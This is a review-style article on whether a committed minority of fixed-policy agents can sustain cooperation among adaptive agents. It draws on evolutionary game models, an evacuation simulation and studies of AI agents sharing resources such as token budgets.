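# Can a committed minority of fixed-policy AI agents stabilise cooperation among learning agents?

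## Committed agents, learning agents and the games they play

In a social dilemma, each member of a group has a reason not to cooperate, but everyone ends up worse off if nobody does. Evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread through a population, offers several explanations for cooperation in these dilemmas. One is a committed minority, a few individuals who always cooperate, even when it leaves them worse off. The idea has a new use now that AI agents (language models that plan, act through software tools and respond to the results in a loop) work beside agents that belong to other people, because developers can release agents with this commitment built in.

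Suppose agents from five firms draw on one daily pool of API credits, which let software call a language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes how such a pool fails. No single agent gains by conserving, so together the agents exhaust the credits well before the reset, and every task stalls, including the tasks of agents that used little. Now suppose that one firm's agents always keep to their share and always take their turn at chores, such as clearing dead jobs out of the queue, while the other four firms' agents keep adapting. The adapting agents might learn to cooperate too, or they might learn to exploit the fifth firm's agents.

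Reid and colleagues expect the worse outcome, in which an operator that sets its agents to show restraint is "quickly out-extracted" by the others. They want the shared platform to enforce limits instead. Their argument rests on the general pressures of repeated competition, not on an experiment with a restrained minority. Some evolutionary models suggest a better outcome. *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (Masuda, 2012) showed mathematically that a small fraction of players who always cooperate can draw a large part of a population into cooperating. *Influence of committed volunteers on helping behavior in emergency evacuations* (Kwak, Lees and colleagues, 2021) found that a few committed volunteers can keep others helping in a simulated evacuation.

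The problem in shared deployments (settings where AI agents run by different parties act on the same resource, task or market) is easy to produce in the laboratory. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of four to sixteen researchers an agent, and the agents competed for an overnight token budget too small for everyone's jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers achieved 64%. Hospitals may face a similar problem. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different manufacturers that share one wireless channel, each deciding alone when to transmit.

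The theory is older than the question of whether a committed minority would help there. Models of mixed human and AI populations usually fix the AI's policy and let the humans adapt. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) uses hard-coded fair agents and leaves learning AI agents for future work.

### What makes an agent committed

A committed agent is one whose policy never changes in response to payoffs or other agents. Papers also call it a zealot, a fixed-strategy agent, a seeded agent or a steering agent. An ordinary agent is any member of the population that can change its behaviour. *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (Cardillo and Masuda, 2019) defines a zealot as an agent that always cooperates and ignores the rule by which everyone else revises strategies, though the others can still copy it.

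A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Freezing a language model's weights therefore doesn't make it committed, because the same weights can behave quite differently after a persuasive message from a peer or a new instruction from the operator. Some models of committed agents relax the requirement a little. Masuda, for example, also studied zealots that return to cooperation only with some probability at each revision and otherwise follow the same rule as the ordinary agents.

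The committed agent's behaviour also has to reach the other agents. They may see it and copy it, or they may earn a payoff from interacting with the committed agent. In Cardillo and Masuda's model, everyone earns a payoff from meeting a zealot, including defectors, who can therefore free-ride on the committed agents.

The agent also has to stay in the population, which mathematical models simply assume. Masuda concedes that zealous cooperators would not evolve under the model's own dynamics, and suggests that they may have different payoffs or may not care about material payoffs. A firm does care about them. If its restrained agents finish fewer jobs than a rival's greedy ones, its customers may leave, and the firm may withdraw the product. On this reading, the objection from Reid and colleagues is mainly about whether committed agents last, and it leaves open how they affect their neighbours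 while they are there.

A committed agent has no authority over the other agents and can influence them only through its own behaviour. It therefore differs from the team lead that Paliskara and colleagues added to their Claude teams, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the rest. The teams did better with a lead at every team size.

A fixed policy can still let an agent's actions depend on its partners' behaviour. An unconditional cooperator cooperates with everyone, while a conditional cooperator follows a fixed rule of cooperating only with partners who have cooperated or have a good reputation. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) includes both types in a model of humans and AI. Its "Samaritan" agents help everybody, including defectors, and its "Discriminatory" agents help only those they consider cooperative. The best-known conditional rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates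 in the first round and then repeats the partner's last move. Unlike unconditional cooperation, conditional cooperation requires the agent to remember its partners or have a trustworthy record of their conduct. In a shared deployment, an operator who can register a fresh identity can escape a bad record.

### Four games for two players

In most of the models, two agents meet and each either cooperates or defects. Both receive R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff) and the defector receives T (the temptation). Kwak and colleagues, like Cardillo and Masuda, set R = 1 and P = 0 and vary T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, so T and S determine the game.

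*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) calls the two reasons to defect greed and fear. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, T − R. Fear is the loss avoided by not being the only cooperator, P − S. The four games differ in which of these are positive.

- Harmony game (T below 1, S above 0): there is no temptation, because cooperating pays better whatever the partner does.
- Snowdrift game, also called hawk-dove (T above 1, S above 0): the temptation is to let a willing partner do the work, although doing it alone still beats leaving it undone.
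- Stag hunt (T below 1, S below 0): the temptation is to play safe, since cooperating is best with a cooperator and costly without one.
- Prisoner's dilemma (T above 1, S below 0): defecting pays better whatever the partner does, so greed and fear pull the same way.

In the snowdrift game, two people are in a car stuck behind a drift. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* gives each person a benefit b for getting home, and clearing the snow takes effort c, which they split if both shovel. With b = 3 and c = 2, each gets 2 if both shovel and 0 if neither does. If only one shovels, that person gets 1 and the other gets 3. Dividing the payoffs by 2 so that R = 1 gives T = 1.5 and S = 0.5.

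A stag hunt between AI agents might be a database migration that works only if both agents pause their own jobs. If only one pauses, it wastes its time (say S = −0.5), while the other gets a little of its own work done (T = 0.5) but gains less than it would have from the finished migration.

The effect of committed cooperators depends a good deal on which game a deployment resembles. An agent that knows its partner will always cooperate no longer has to fear defection, so in the stag hunt its best reply is to cooperate. In the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma, its best reply is to defect because it still gains by exploiting a cooperator, and knowing that its partner will cooperate, if anything, makes defecting safer.

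### The volunteer's dilemma

Many shared tasks involve more than two agents but need only some of them to act. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a group in which one volunteer can supply a good that everyone enjoys. Each member would rather someone else volunteered, but they all lose if nobody does. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, each member's best choice depends on what the others do.

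In the general version, everyone gains b if at least k people each pay a cost c, where c is smaller than b. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2023), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, credit this form to Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984). *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) analyses a variant in which volunteers pay even when fewer than k come forward. In this variant, with b = 1, c = 0.3 and k = 2, an agent that volunteers alone ends with −0.3. Volunteering raises an agent's payoff from 0 to 0.7 if exactly one other agent has volunteered, but lowers it from 1 to 0.7 if two others already have.

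Committed volunteers can therefore encourage or discourage volunteering by others, depending on how many there are. In this example, one committed volunteer gives an ordinary agent a reason to volunteer, because only one more is needed. With two committed volunteers, that reason disappears. This second effect is usually called crowding out, a fall in others' contributions because committed agents already supply what is needed. With only two players, the game is a limiting case of the earlier snowdrift game when k = 1 and of the earlier stag hunt when k = 2.

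Diekmann connected the volunteer's dilemma with diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of bystanders to leave a task to one another. The token-budget experiment showed a similar pattern. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. The comparison is rough because teams of different sizes faced different scenarios and the task was not a pure volunteer's dilemma. Still, it suggests that a large group of AI agents can't be relied on to produce a volunteer.

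### How ordinary agents change

In most evolutionary models, ordinary agents change by imitation: an agent looks at another agent and copies its strategy, more often when that agent earns more. The usual formula is the Fermi rule, which *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* took over from statistical physics:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff advantage of the agent copied))

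The selection strength β sets how strongly payoff differences affect whom an agent copies. At β = 0, an agent has a 50% chance of copying any agent it compares itself with, whatever their payoffs. As β grows very large, agents copy anyone who earns more and nobody who earns less.

Suppose an ordinary defector compares itself with a committed cooperator who earns 0.2 less. At β = 10, the value in Kwak and colleagues' simulation, the defector switches to cooperation with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or about 12%. At β = 1, the probability is about 45%. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) points out that an agent under this rule may well adopt a strategy that is strictly worse for it. Where defection pays more, committed cooperators depend on these mistakes to convert a defector now and then. They never switch to defection themselves, but an ordinary cooperator who compares itself with a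 defector earning 0.2 more will switch with probability 88% at β = 10.

Own-reward learning works without looking at anyone else's earnings. The agent tries actions, keeps a running score for each, and mostly picks the action with the highest score. The standard example is Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, which Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, write as

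new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (reward + γ × best score available next)

The parameter α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose a learner with α = 0.1 and γ = 0 scores both actions at 0.8 and plays a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5 against a committed agent that always cooperates. One round of cooperating raises the learner's score for cooperation to 0.82, but one round of defecting raises its score for defection to 0.87, so the committed agent is in effect training the learner to exploit it.

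A conditional cooperator, such as tit-for-tat, gives a learner an incentive to cooperate. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 10 in total and constant defection earns 1.5. Against an unconditional cooperator, constant cooperation still earns 10, but constant defection earns 15. *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024) reports this pattern among Q-learners on a grid where each agent has four neighbours. Those with no tit-for-tat neighbours preferred defection in every situation, and those with two or more preferred cooperation in every situation.

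Neither account fits people exactly. Zheng and colleagues cite behavioural experiments in which imitation explained about 62% of strategic choices, and others in which people responded to what their neighbours did rather than to what they earned. Agents from different firms will probably also respond to actions rather than earnings, because logs and monitoring stop at each organisation's boundary. An agent can often see that a rival's agent has taken more credits, but not what the rival gained from them. Payoff-based copying seems more plausible among operators, who may notice that a competitor's product does better and reconfigure their own. A language-model agent may also change course simply because of a message it has just read, which doesn't match the textbook form of either account.

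Whether agents imitate others or learn from their own rewards matters even without committed agents. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) proved that rules based purely on comparing payoffs between members, such as the Fermi rule, put an upper bound on how often a population cooperates in the dilemmas they studied. Cooperation can exceed that bound when agents judge an action against their own alternatives or aspirations. A result about committed agents among imitators therefore can't be assumed to hold among agents that learn from their own rewards.

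### Three meanings of "stabilise"

A committed minority may stabilise cooperation in the sense that the good is provided. For example, the credits last until the reset, or the injured person gets out of the room. This may be all that matters to a user, and it can happen while the ordinary agents do nothing. If a task needs two volunteers and a group of ten contains two committed agents, the task gets done every time while the other eight free-ride.

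A stricter meaning is that the ordinary agents themselves cooperate. Whether a study can detect this depends on which agents it counts. Cardillo and Masuda report the fraction of cooperators among the normal agents, excluding the zealots. Kwak and colleagues count committed and uncommitted volunteers together and compare the total with the ten volunteers present at the start. With ten committed volunteers, this total can't fall below its starting level, even if nobody else volunteers.

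The most demanding meaning of "stabilise" is that cooperation survives the removal of the committed agents. An operator who plans to seed a market for a few months and then stop paying needs cooperation to be stable in this sense. Whether it is depends partly on the payoffs. Suppose everyone cooperates when the committed agents leave. In a stag hunt, a lone defector earns less than the cooperators around it, so defection has no advantage that would help it spread. In a prisoner's dilemma or a snowdrift game, the lone defector earns more. Pure imitators might still cooperate for a while because they have no defector to copy. But Q-learners normally try a random action every so often, so one of them will eventually defect and find that it earns more.

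## The evacuation simulation

Kwak and colleagues simulated an evacuation in which committed agents volunteer to wait beside the injured, while ordinary agents who won't help leave. The pool of possible recruits therefore shrinks as the evacuation goes on. Earlier models of committed cooperators had mostly kept the population fixed.

The simulated room measures 10 m by 10 m and holds 100 people. Ten are injured and can't get out alone. The other 90 head for a corridor 5 m long and 2 m wide, with safety at the far end. Moving an injured person takes two volunteers. At the start, the program picks one volunteer for each injured person from the people within 3 m, so all ten volunteers still need a partner. Between zero and ten of them are committed, which means they won't give up. Raising the number of committed volunteers doesn't change the total number of volunteers at the start.

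### The earlier model

Kwak, Lees and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations using Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, had used the same room without committed volunteers. One helper was enough for each injured person, and people didn't copy one another. A rescue was worth U to everyone in the game, and helping cost K. In equilibrium, each of N people helps with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between helping and standing by:

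probability of helping = 1 − (K/U)^(1/(N − 1))

With K/U = 0.2, each person in a pair helps with probability 80%, but each person in a group of ten helps with probability only 16%. The chance that at least one person helps falls much less, from 96% to 83%. Across 30 runs per setting, volunteers tended to rescue everyone when helping required little sacrifice and to leave some people behind when it required a lot.

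Agents in the 2020 model don't respond to seeing someone else help. Kwak and colleagues suggested using an evolutionary game to add this response, and the later simulation does so. But it also replaces the volunteer's dilemma with the two-player payoffs R, S, T and P. Each agent averages the payoffs from its neighbours, so a bystander earns T from a nearby volunteer whether or not anyone still needs help, and the payoffs therefore can't represent crowding out.

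### How copying and walking affect each other

Every 0.2 seconds, each person who can walk compares average payoffs with one random neighbour within 3 m and copies that neighbour's strategy with a probability given by the Fermi rule (β = 10). A bystander who copies a volunteer who still lacks a partner turns round and walks to the injured person. A volunteer who gives up before finding a partner heads for the exit. After 60 seconds of preparation, the two volunteers carry the injured person out at 0.6 m/s, half the normal walking speed. As people walk, their neighbours within 3 m change, and this changes the next round of the game. Movement follows a standard "social force" model, in which each person accelerates towards a goal while other people and the walls push back.

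A rough calculation shows how quickly volunteers give up without commitment. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, where everyone has 20 neighbours and two of them are volunteers, a volunteer earns −0.08 on average and a bystander earns 0.15. A bystander who looks at a volunteer has a 9% chance of copying them, while a volunteer who looks at a bystander has a 91% chance of giving up. Since most neighbours are bystanders, an uncommitted volunteer lasts about a quarter of a second.

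In each round there is also roughly an 8% chance that one of the 18 bystanders will join a given volunteer, so a volunteer who stays put can expect a partner within two or three seconds. Ordinary volunteers usually give up before then, while committed ones keep waiting. Kwak and colleagues describe only volunteers without a partner as giving up. If volunteers who find a partner never give up, waiting those few seconds may be most of what a committed volunteer contributes.

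### What counts as success

The main measure is the cooperation level:

cooperation level = (final number of volunteers − 10) / 10

The level is 1 when there are 20 volunteers, enough to rescue all ten injured people, and −1 when every volunteer has given up. Even at a level of 1, 70 of the 90 people who can walk are bystanders.

The complete rescue probability is the share of runs in which all ten injured people get out. Kwak and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each combination of T, S and number of committed volunteers, then used the two measures to sort the combinations of T and S into four phases:

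- Full cooperation: every run ends in complete rescue.
- Partial cooperation: some runs end in complete rescue, and the cooperation level is above 0.
- Partial defection: no run ends in complete rescue, and the cooperation level is between −1 and 0.
- Full defection: no volunteers remain in any run.

### What the committed volunteers changed

In the harmony and snowdrift games, where S was positive, the cooperation level was close to 1 for most payoffs, regardless of how many volunteers were committed. A volunteer surrounded by bystanders earns a positive payoff in these games, so helping can spread even without committed volunteers. In the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, where S was negative, the cooperation level approached 1 as the number of committed volunteers rose to ten.

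With one committed volunteer, the full defection phase disappeared. Kwak and colleagues interpret this as preventing the outcome in which nobody is rescued, but the phase would disappear anyway because the cooperation level counts the committed volunteer and so can't fall below −0.9. That volunteer still can't carry anyone without a partner, so it remains possible that nobody is rescued.

Increasing the number of committed volunteers from one to six barely changed the sizes of the phases. From six volunteers upward, the partial defection phase shrank and the partial cooperation phase grew. With more than eight, full cooperation covered a much larger share of the payoff combinations. Kwak and colleagues conclude that extra committed volunteers help only above a minimum number. They compare this to the critical mass that Cardillo and Masuda found in fixed populations, where the stag hunt tipped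 into full cooperation when about 15% of the population was committed.

The comparison may be misleading. Suppose that each committed volunteer recruits one partner and all the other volunteers give up. Each additional committed volunteer then saves one more person, up to all ten, so there is no threshold. The final number of volunteers is twice the number committed, so the cooperation level is negative with up to four committed volunteers, zero with five and positive with six or more. Because zero is the boundary between partial defection and partial cooperation, sorting the results into these phases would make a steady benefit look like a jump at six. Complete rescue would also come late, because each of the ten injured people needs a committed volunteer.

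The simulation is messier than this, since some ordinary volunteers find partners and some committed ones may not. But we can't tell from the phase sizes whether each committed volunteer adds a steady benefit or whether the benefit requires a critical mass. A planner who concluded from those sizes that the second to fifth committed volunteers add nothing might leave four people behind in the room.

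The probability of a complete rescue is better evidence that ordinary agents change, because ten committed volunteers can't complete a rescue unless ten other people join them. For given payoffs, this probability tended to rise with the number of committed volunteers.

### Why the exit matters

The share of volunteers among the people still in the room can rise even if nobody changes their mind, because bystanders leave sooner. In the 2020 model, with the same room and walking speed, most people had left after about ten seconds, whereas volunteers need a minute of preparation after they reach an injured person.

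Whether this helps depends on the payoffs. If a share x of everyone's neighbours are volunteers, a bystander earns x(T − 1) − (1 − x)S more than a volunteer. The table gives this difference for three games, first in a crowd with few volunteers and then after many bystanders have left.

| Game | Bystander's advantage when 10% of neighbours volunteer | Bystander's advantage when 50% volunteer |
|---|---:|---:|
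| Stag hunt (T = 0.5, S = −0.2) | 0.13 | −0.15 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (T = 1.5, S = −0.2) | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Snowdrift (T = 1.6, S = 0.2) | −0.12 | 0.20 |

In the stag hunt, the departures make helping more rewarding than standing by. In the snowdrift game, they make it less rewarding, because a volunteer does well among bystanders and fewer bystanders remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, standing by has the higher payoff throughout, and the departures widen the gap. They can still increase cooperation, because a bystander who picks a neighbour at random is now more likely to pick a volunteer. In this example, that effect outweighs the wider payoff gap, and the chance that a bystander converts in a given round rises from about 0.9% to 1.5%.

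To measure the mix of neighbours directly, Kwak and colleagues divided the share of volunteers around a typical bystander by the share of bystanders around a typical volunteer. A higher ratio means that bystanders have more chances to start helping, relative to volunteers' chances to give up. With ten committed volunteers and the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the table, the ratio was higher in the evacuation than in a fixed population. With two committed volunteers and the snowdrift payoffs, it was lower than in a fixed population for the first 22 seconds.

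The fixed-population figures come from equations in which all 90 people stay and anyone can meet anyone. Compared with those equations, the evacuation raised the cooperation level in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma by up to 0.9, equivalent to nine extra volunteers, when many volunteers were committed. When few were committed, it lowered the level by up to 1.2, equivalent to twelve fewer volunteers, in harmony and snowdrift games with S close to zero.

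People leaving probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The equations also leave out the room, the walking and the pairing, and an uncommitted volunteer can give up at any point. The layout of the room is probably a minor factor. When Kwak and colleagues extended the range at which people notice one another from 3 m to 6 m, cooperation improved in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma if many volunteers were committed. Extending it further, up to 15 m, made little difference, even though that range covers the whole room. The departures and the pairing of volunteers are therefore likelier causes, and running the same simulation with the door shut would help to separate them.

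The exit also limits how long committed cooperators have to influence bystanders. *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (2013) reports that a single committed cooperator in a fixed population eventually converts everyone, even in a prisoner's dilemma, but that this can take a very long time. A bystander who leaves within ten seconds makes only about 50 copying decisions.

Other models with changing population sizes also give different results from fixed-population models. *Evolutionary game theory in growing populations* (2010) describes a temporary rise in cooperation while a population grows, especially when it starts small. McAvoy, Fraiman and colleagues (2017), in *Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size*, modelled populations that can die out without enough cooperators. Starting from five cooperators and five defectors, about 85% of runs ended in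 rapid extinction. In the rest, the defectors disappeared first and the cooperators thrived. They also found that cooperators can become more numerous while their share of the population falls. In an evacuation, their share can rise without any increase in their number. The cooperation level counts volunteers, so it does not rise when only their share does.

### How strongly people follow payoffs

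The results depend heavily on β. At β = 0.1, payoffs made almost no difference to the cooperation level. Only partial cooperation and partial defection occurred at β = 1 or below, while full cooperation and full defection appeared at higher values. The effect of committed volunteers on the phases was clearest near β = 10, the value used in the main simulation, and faded as β increased further.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma example, in which the bystander earned 0.23 more than the volunteer, suggests why. A bystander who compares payoffs with that volunteer has a 49% chance of switching to helping at β = 0.1, a 9% chance at β = 10, and about a one in ten billion chance at β = 100. A committed volunteer can wait for a neighbour to switch by mistake, but at β = 100 the neighbour almost never will. Kwak and colleagues took β = 10 from earlier modelling work, not from observations of people,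 so the size of the effect in a real crowd is unknown.

### What the simulation leaves out

As in the mathematical models, free-riding never drives the committed volunteers out. The volunteers also start in ideal positions, one beside each injured person. A bystander who escapes never returns, but in a shared deployment, an agent that took more than its share of credits today will probably be back tomorrow. There is therefore no reason to expect the mix of agents to improve during the day.

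Helping spreads only by copying, and the people who copy are assumed to know what their neighbours earn. If bystanders learned from their own rewards instead, a committed volunteer could teach them to stand by whenever T is above 1. The payoffs also don't depend on what happens in the evacuation. Someone who spends a minute preparing to carry an injured person earns the same S or R as someone who has just agreed to help, and nobody earns anything extra when the injured person reaches safety.

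Kwak and colleagues ran no experiment with people. They proposed tests in virtual environments, where researchers can study emergencies without putting anyone at risk.

### The nearest extensions and tests

A later simulation supports the idea that committed agents need imitators. Zablotsky, Kuperman and Bouzat (2024), in *Pedestrian evacuations with imitation of cooperative behavior*, added permanently calm people to a crowd of 250 hurried ones. The calm people either moved more slowly or kept more distance from others. Hurried people copied this behaviour while within 1 m of a calm person and went back to hurrying when farther away. In a square room, the largest reduction in the time for 80% of the crowd to leave ranged from 7% to 57%, depending on how the calm people behaved, even though adding them made the crowd larger. Without imitation, adding calm people did not significantly reduce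 the time.

Adding calm people helped only up to a point. In the setting with the 7% reduction, the best number was about 30, and beyond about 50 the evacuation took longer than with no calm people at all. In a corridor 180 m long, about ten were enough to cut the time by more than 30%. But Zablotsky and colleagues built the imitation into the rules, so a hurried person near a calm one could not free-ride. The imitation also stopped as soon as the calm person was out of range, so the calm behaviour could not persist without calm people nearby.

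In experiments with people, the closest equivalent to a committed volunteer is the computer-controlled partner in *Increased costs reduce reciprocal helping behaviour of humans in a virtual evacuation* (Bode, Miller and colleagues, 2015). The participants were 570 visitors to London's Science Museum, who each steered a figure out of a building on a screen. The partner always opened a door for the visitor first, and the visitor could then make a detour to open one in return. Nobody told the visitors that a computer controlled the partner. The share who let the partner out fell from 55% to 27% as the detour grew.

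So even a partner that helped every time often got nothing back. The experiment can't show how much the partner's help mattered, because Bode and colleagues had no comparison group whose partner refused to help. Visitors who had tried to open a door for the partner at the first opportunity were at least 1.5 times as likely to help at the second, so some of the helping was probably due to the kind of person playing.

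People also help without an example to follow. *Patterns of cooperation during collective emergencies in the help-or-escape social dilemma* (Moussaïd and Trauernicht, 2016) describes a timed game in which 104 participants could give up some of their own chance of escape to improve the chances of others. On average, they gave up about 43% of it in the emergency condition, almost exactly as much as in the calm one. They got no reward for helping and had no committed volunteer to copy. A simulation in which people help only by copying others may therefore underestimate how many would help anyway and overestimate how much they need a committed minority. *Avoid All the Competitive Ones* (Kim, Song and Nie, 2026) studied 124 adults after a fire drill and found that the intention to help was the strongest predictor of helping, but both were self-reported and the drill had no committed volunteers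 either.

Evacuation simulations have since begun to use language models in place of payoff rules. In *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (Calzolari, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), an open-weight model from OpenAI decided whether each simulated office worker would stop to help a panicking colleague. Workers with a neutral or agreeable personality always helped, and those with a conscientious or open one always refused. The prompts for the conscientious and open workers also described them as selfish, unaltruistic and uncooperative, which makes their refusals less surprising. A prompt can evidently produce a nearly unconditional helper, at least in one simple scene. But Calzolari and colleagues had each worker decide separately and didn't test whether workers who had refused would change their minds after seeing a colleague help.

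## Mathematical models of two-player games with committed cooperators

The mathematical models leave out the walking, pairing and departures of the evacuation simulation, and the population is usually so large that random effects average out. A single equation can then describe how the share of ordinary agents who cooperate changes over time.

### The rate equation

Let x be the share of ordinary agents who cooperate, and y the number of committed cooperators per ordinary agent. Ten committed agents among 100 ordinary ones give y = 0.1. They make up y/(1 + y), or about 9%, of the whole population. For the Fermi rule, Cardillo and Masuda write the rate of change of x as gains minus losses:

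gains = (1 − x) × (x + y)/(1 + y) × 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ))

losses = x × (1 − x)/(1 + y) × 1/(1 + exp(βΔ))

A gain occurs when an ordinary defector looks at a cooperator, ordinary or committed, and copies it. A loss occurs when an ordinary cooperator looks at a defector and copies it. In each line, the first factor is the share of ordinary agents who could make the switch, the second is the chance of looking at someone with the other strategy, and the third is the chance of copying. Δ is a cooperator's average payoff minus a defector's:

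Δ = [(x + y)(1 − T) + (1 − x)S]/(1 + y)

Defectors can copy committed agents, but committed agents never stop cooperating. If no ordinary agent cooperates, x = 0 and there are no cooperators to lose. The gains are y/(1 + y) times the chance of copying, which may be tiny but is never zero. So with any committed agents present, the population can't stay in a state where no ordinary agent cooperates.

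The rise in x depends on Δ, which also contains y. When T is above 1, defectors can both copy and exploit committed agents.

The equation is easy to solve for T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, because a defector then earns exactly 0.5 more than a cooperator whatever everyone else does. Gains and losses balance at

x = y/(exp(0.5β) − 1)

With y = 0.1, the share of ordinary agents who cooperate is 0.07% at β = 10 and 15% at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the formula gives a value above 1, so every ordinary agent ends up cooperating.

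### When everyone ends up cooperating

Masuda used a different copying rule, the Moran process. An ordinary agent copies the strategy of a "parent", chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, 1 − w + w × payoff, where the selection strength w runs from 0 to 1. The game has R = 1, S = P = 0 and T > 1.

Suppose that nearly every ordinary agent cooperates. A cooperator's fitness is then 1, and a stray defector's is 1 + w(T − 1). The defector can copy any of the 1 + y cooperators per ordinary agent, but it can win over only the ordinary ones. Defection therefore dies out if 1 + y is at least 1 + w(T − 1), which rearranges to Masuda's condition:

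T ≤ 1 + y/w

The condition guarantees full cooperation from any starting point. The balance of gains over losses is positive at x = 0 and concave in x, so if it is also positive near x = 1, it is positive everywhere in between.

At T = 1.5, full cooperation requires y to reach 0.05 (about 5% of the whole population) when w = 0.1, but 0.5 (about 33%) when w = 1. With fewer committed agents, cooperation is partial. At w = 1, the formula for partial cooperation reduces to x = y/(T − 1), so each committed agent keeps two ordinary agents cooperating on average at T = 1.5, but only about 0.67 at T = 2.5.

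Masuda calls w = 1 strong selection, but it is mild compared with values used in the Fermi rule. Under that rule, the same reasoning gives full cooperation only if 1 + y is at least exp(β(T − 1)). At T = 1.5, w = 1 requires about the same share of committed agents as β = 0.8, while β = 10, the value in the evacuation simulation, would require 147 committed agents for every ordinary one. The claim that a small minority is enough therefore holds only where payoffs have a weak influence on copying. Masuda defends weak selection by citing an experiment in which people failed to copy the best performer about 30% of the time. Software agents that pick strategies by measured returns may need a larger committed group.

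Masuda's imperfect zealots were about as effective when their probability of returning to cooperation at each revision was 0.9 as when it was 1, while the number of zealots mattered a good deal. An AI agent that sometimes lapses but soon recovers may therefore be nearly as useful as one that never lapses.

### The stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game

In the stag hunt, Cardillo and Masuda found a critical mass of committed cooperators above which full cooperation is the only possible outcome. Without committed cooperators, the population moves to full cooperation if it starts above a tipping point and to full defection if it starts below. Adding committed cooperators lowers the tipping point and raises cooperation in the low-cooperation state slightly above zero. At the critical mass, the low-cooperation state and the tipping point meet and disappear.

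Cardillo and Masuda give three thresholds for the stag hunt. These aren't directly comparable because the simulation counts committed agents as a share of all agents, whereas the equations count them per ordinary agent.

| Setting | β | Payoffs | Threshold as reported | Share of all agents |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Simulation with 10,000 agents | 10 | Arbitrary example | 0.15 | 15% |
| Infinite population | 10 | T = 0.5, S = −0.5 | 0.4 | 29% |
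| Infinite population | 1 | T = 0.5, S = −0.5 | 0.08 | 7% |

The infinite-population payoffs in the table come from an appendix on another copying rule, but they are consistent with the tipping point of x = 0.5 that Cardillo and Masuda report for a population without zealots. Differences in payoffs alone may explain the gap between 15% and 29%. Solving the rate equation at β = 10 gives a threshold of 27% of all agents for S = −0.5 and 16% for S = −0.3, so a smaller loss from cooperating alone reduces the number needed by about 40%. A planner therefore can't apply the 15% figure to another stag hunt without knowing its payoffs.

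At β = 100, there is no longer a critical mass, because defectors almost never copy a lower earner and a population that starts out defecting keeps defecting. Committed agents still help if some ordinary agents already cooperate. With these payoffs, setting y = 0.2 lowers the tipping point from 50% to about 40% of ordinary agents cooperating.

In the prisoner's dilemma, committed agents had little effect at β = 10. Weaker selection increased cooperation, but gradually and without a critical mass.

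In the snowdrift game, committed cooperators reduced cooperation among ordinary agents under strong selection. With T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, half the population cooperates when there are no committed agents. If selection is very strong, agents switch until cooperating and defecting give the same payoff, which happens here when half of all agents, including committed ones, cooperate. If ten committed cooperators join 100 ordinary agents, the total settles at 55 cooperators out of 110. Ten of those are committed, so the number of ordinary cooperators falls from 50 to 45. This crowding out is more abrupt in larger groups that need a fixed number of volunteers.

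Masuda had found the opposite with the same payoffs, with committed agents raising cooperation among ordinary agents well above half. Selection strength explains the difference. In the example with ten committed agents, the Fermi equation gives 47 ordinary cooperators at β = 10 but 62 at β = 1, and Masuda's equation gives 60 even at w = 1. For a small committed minority, the effect changes from helpful to harmful as β rises past 4. So in the snowdrift game, an operator would need to know how strongly agents respond to payoffs to predict whether committed cooperators would increase cooperation.

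### Copying rules and networks

Cardillo and Masuda also tested replicator dynamics, the rule on which Masuda's condition is based. The main text says that a critical mass of 0.3 committed agents per ordinary agent exists in every game, whether selection is strong or weak. An appendix, however, lists 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 0.06 for the stag hunt and no value for the snowdrift game, all at w = 0.49. Masuda's condition gives 0.245 for both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game at T = 1.5 and w = 0.49. The appendix's 0.5 is the value for w = 1, so it is probably an error. If so, 0.3 is enough in all three games at the selection strengths in the article, but it isn't the minimum for any of them.

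Networks matter mostly when some agents have far more neighbours than others. Cardillo and Masuda placed 1,000 agents on three kinds of network with an average of six neighbours each, chose the committed agents at random and started all the others as defectors. On regular and random networks, the results resembled those for a mixed population. On a scale-free network, which has a few highly connected hubs, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose sharply once more than a quarter of the agents were committed. (The text gives S = 0.5 for this case, which would make it a snowdrift game, so −0.5 seems more likely.)

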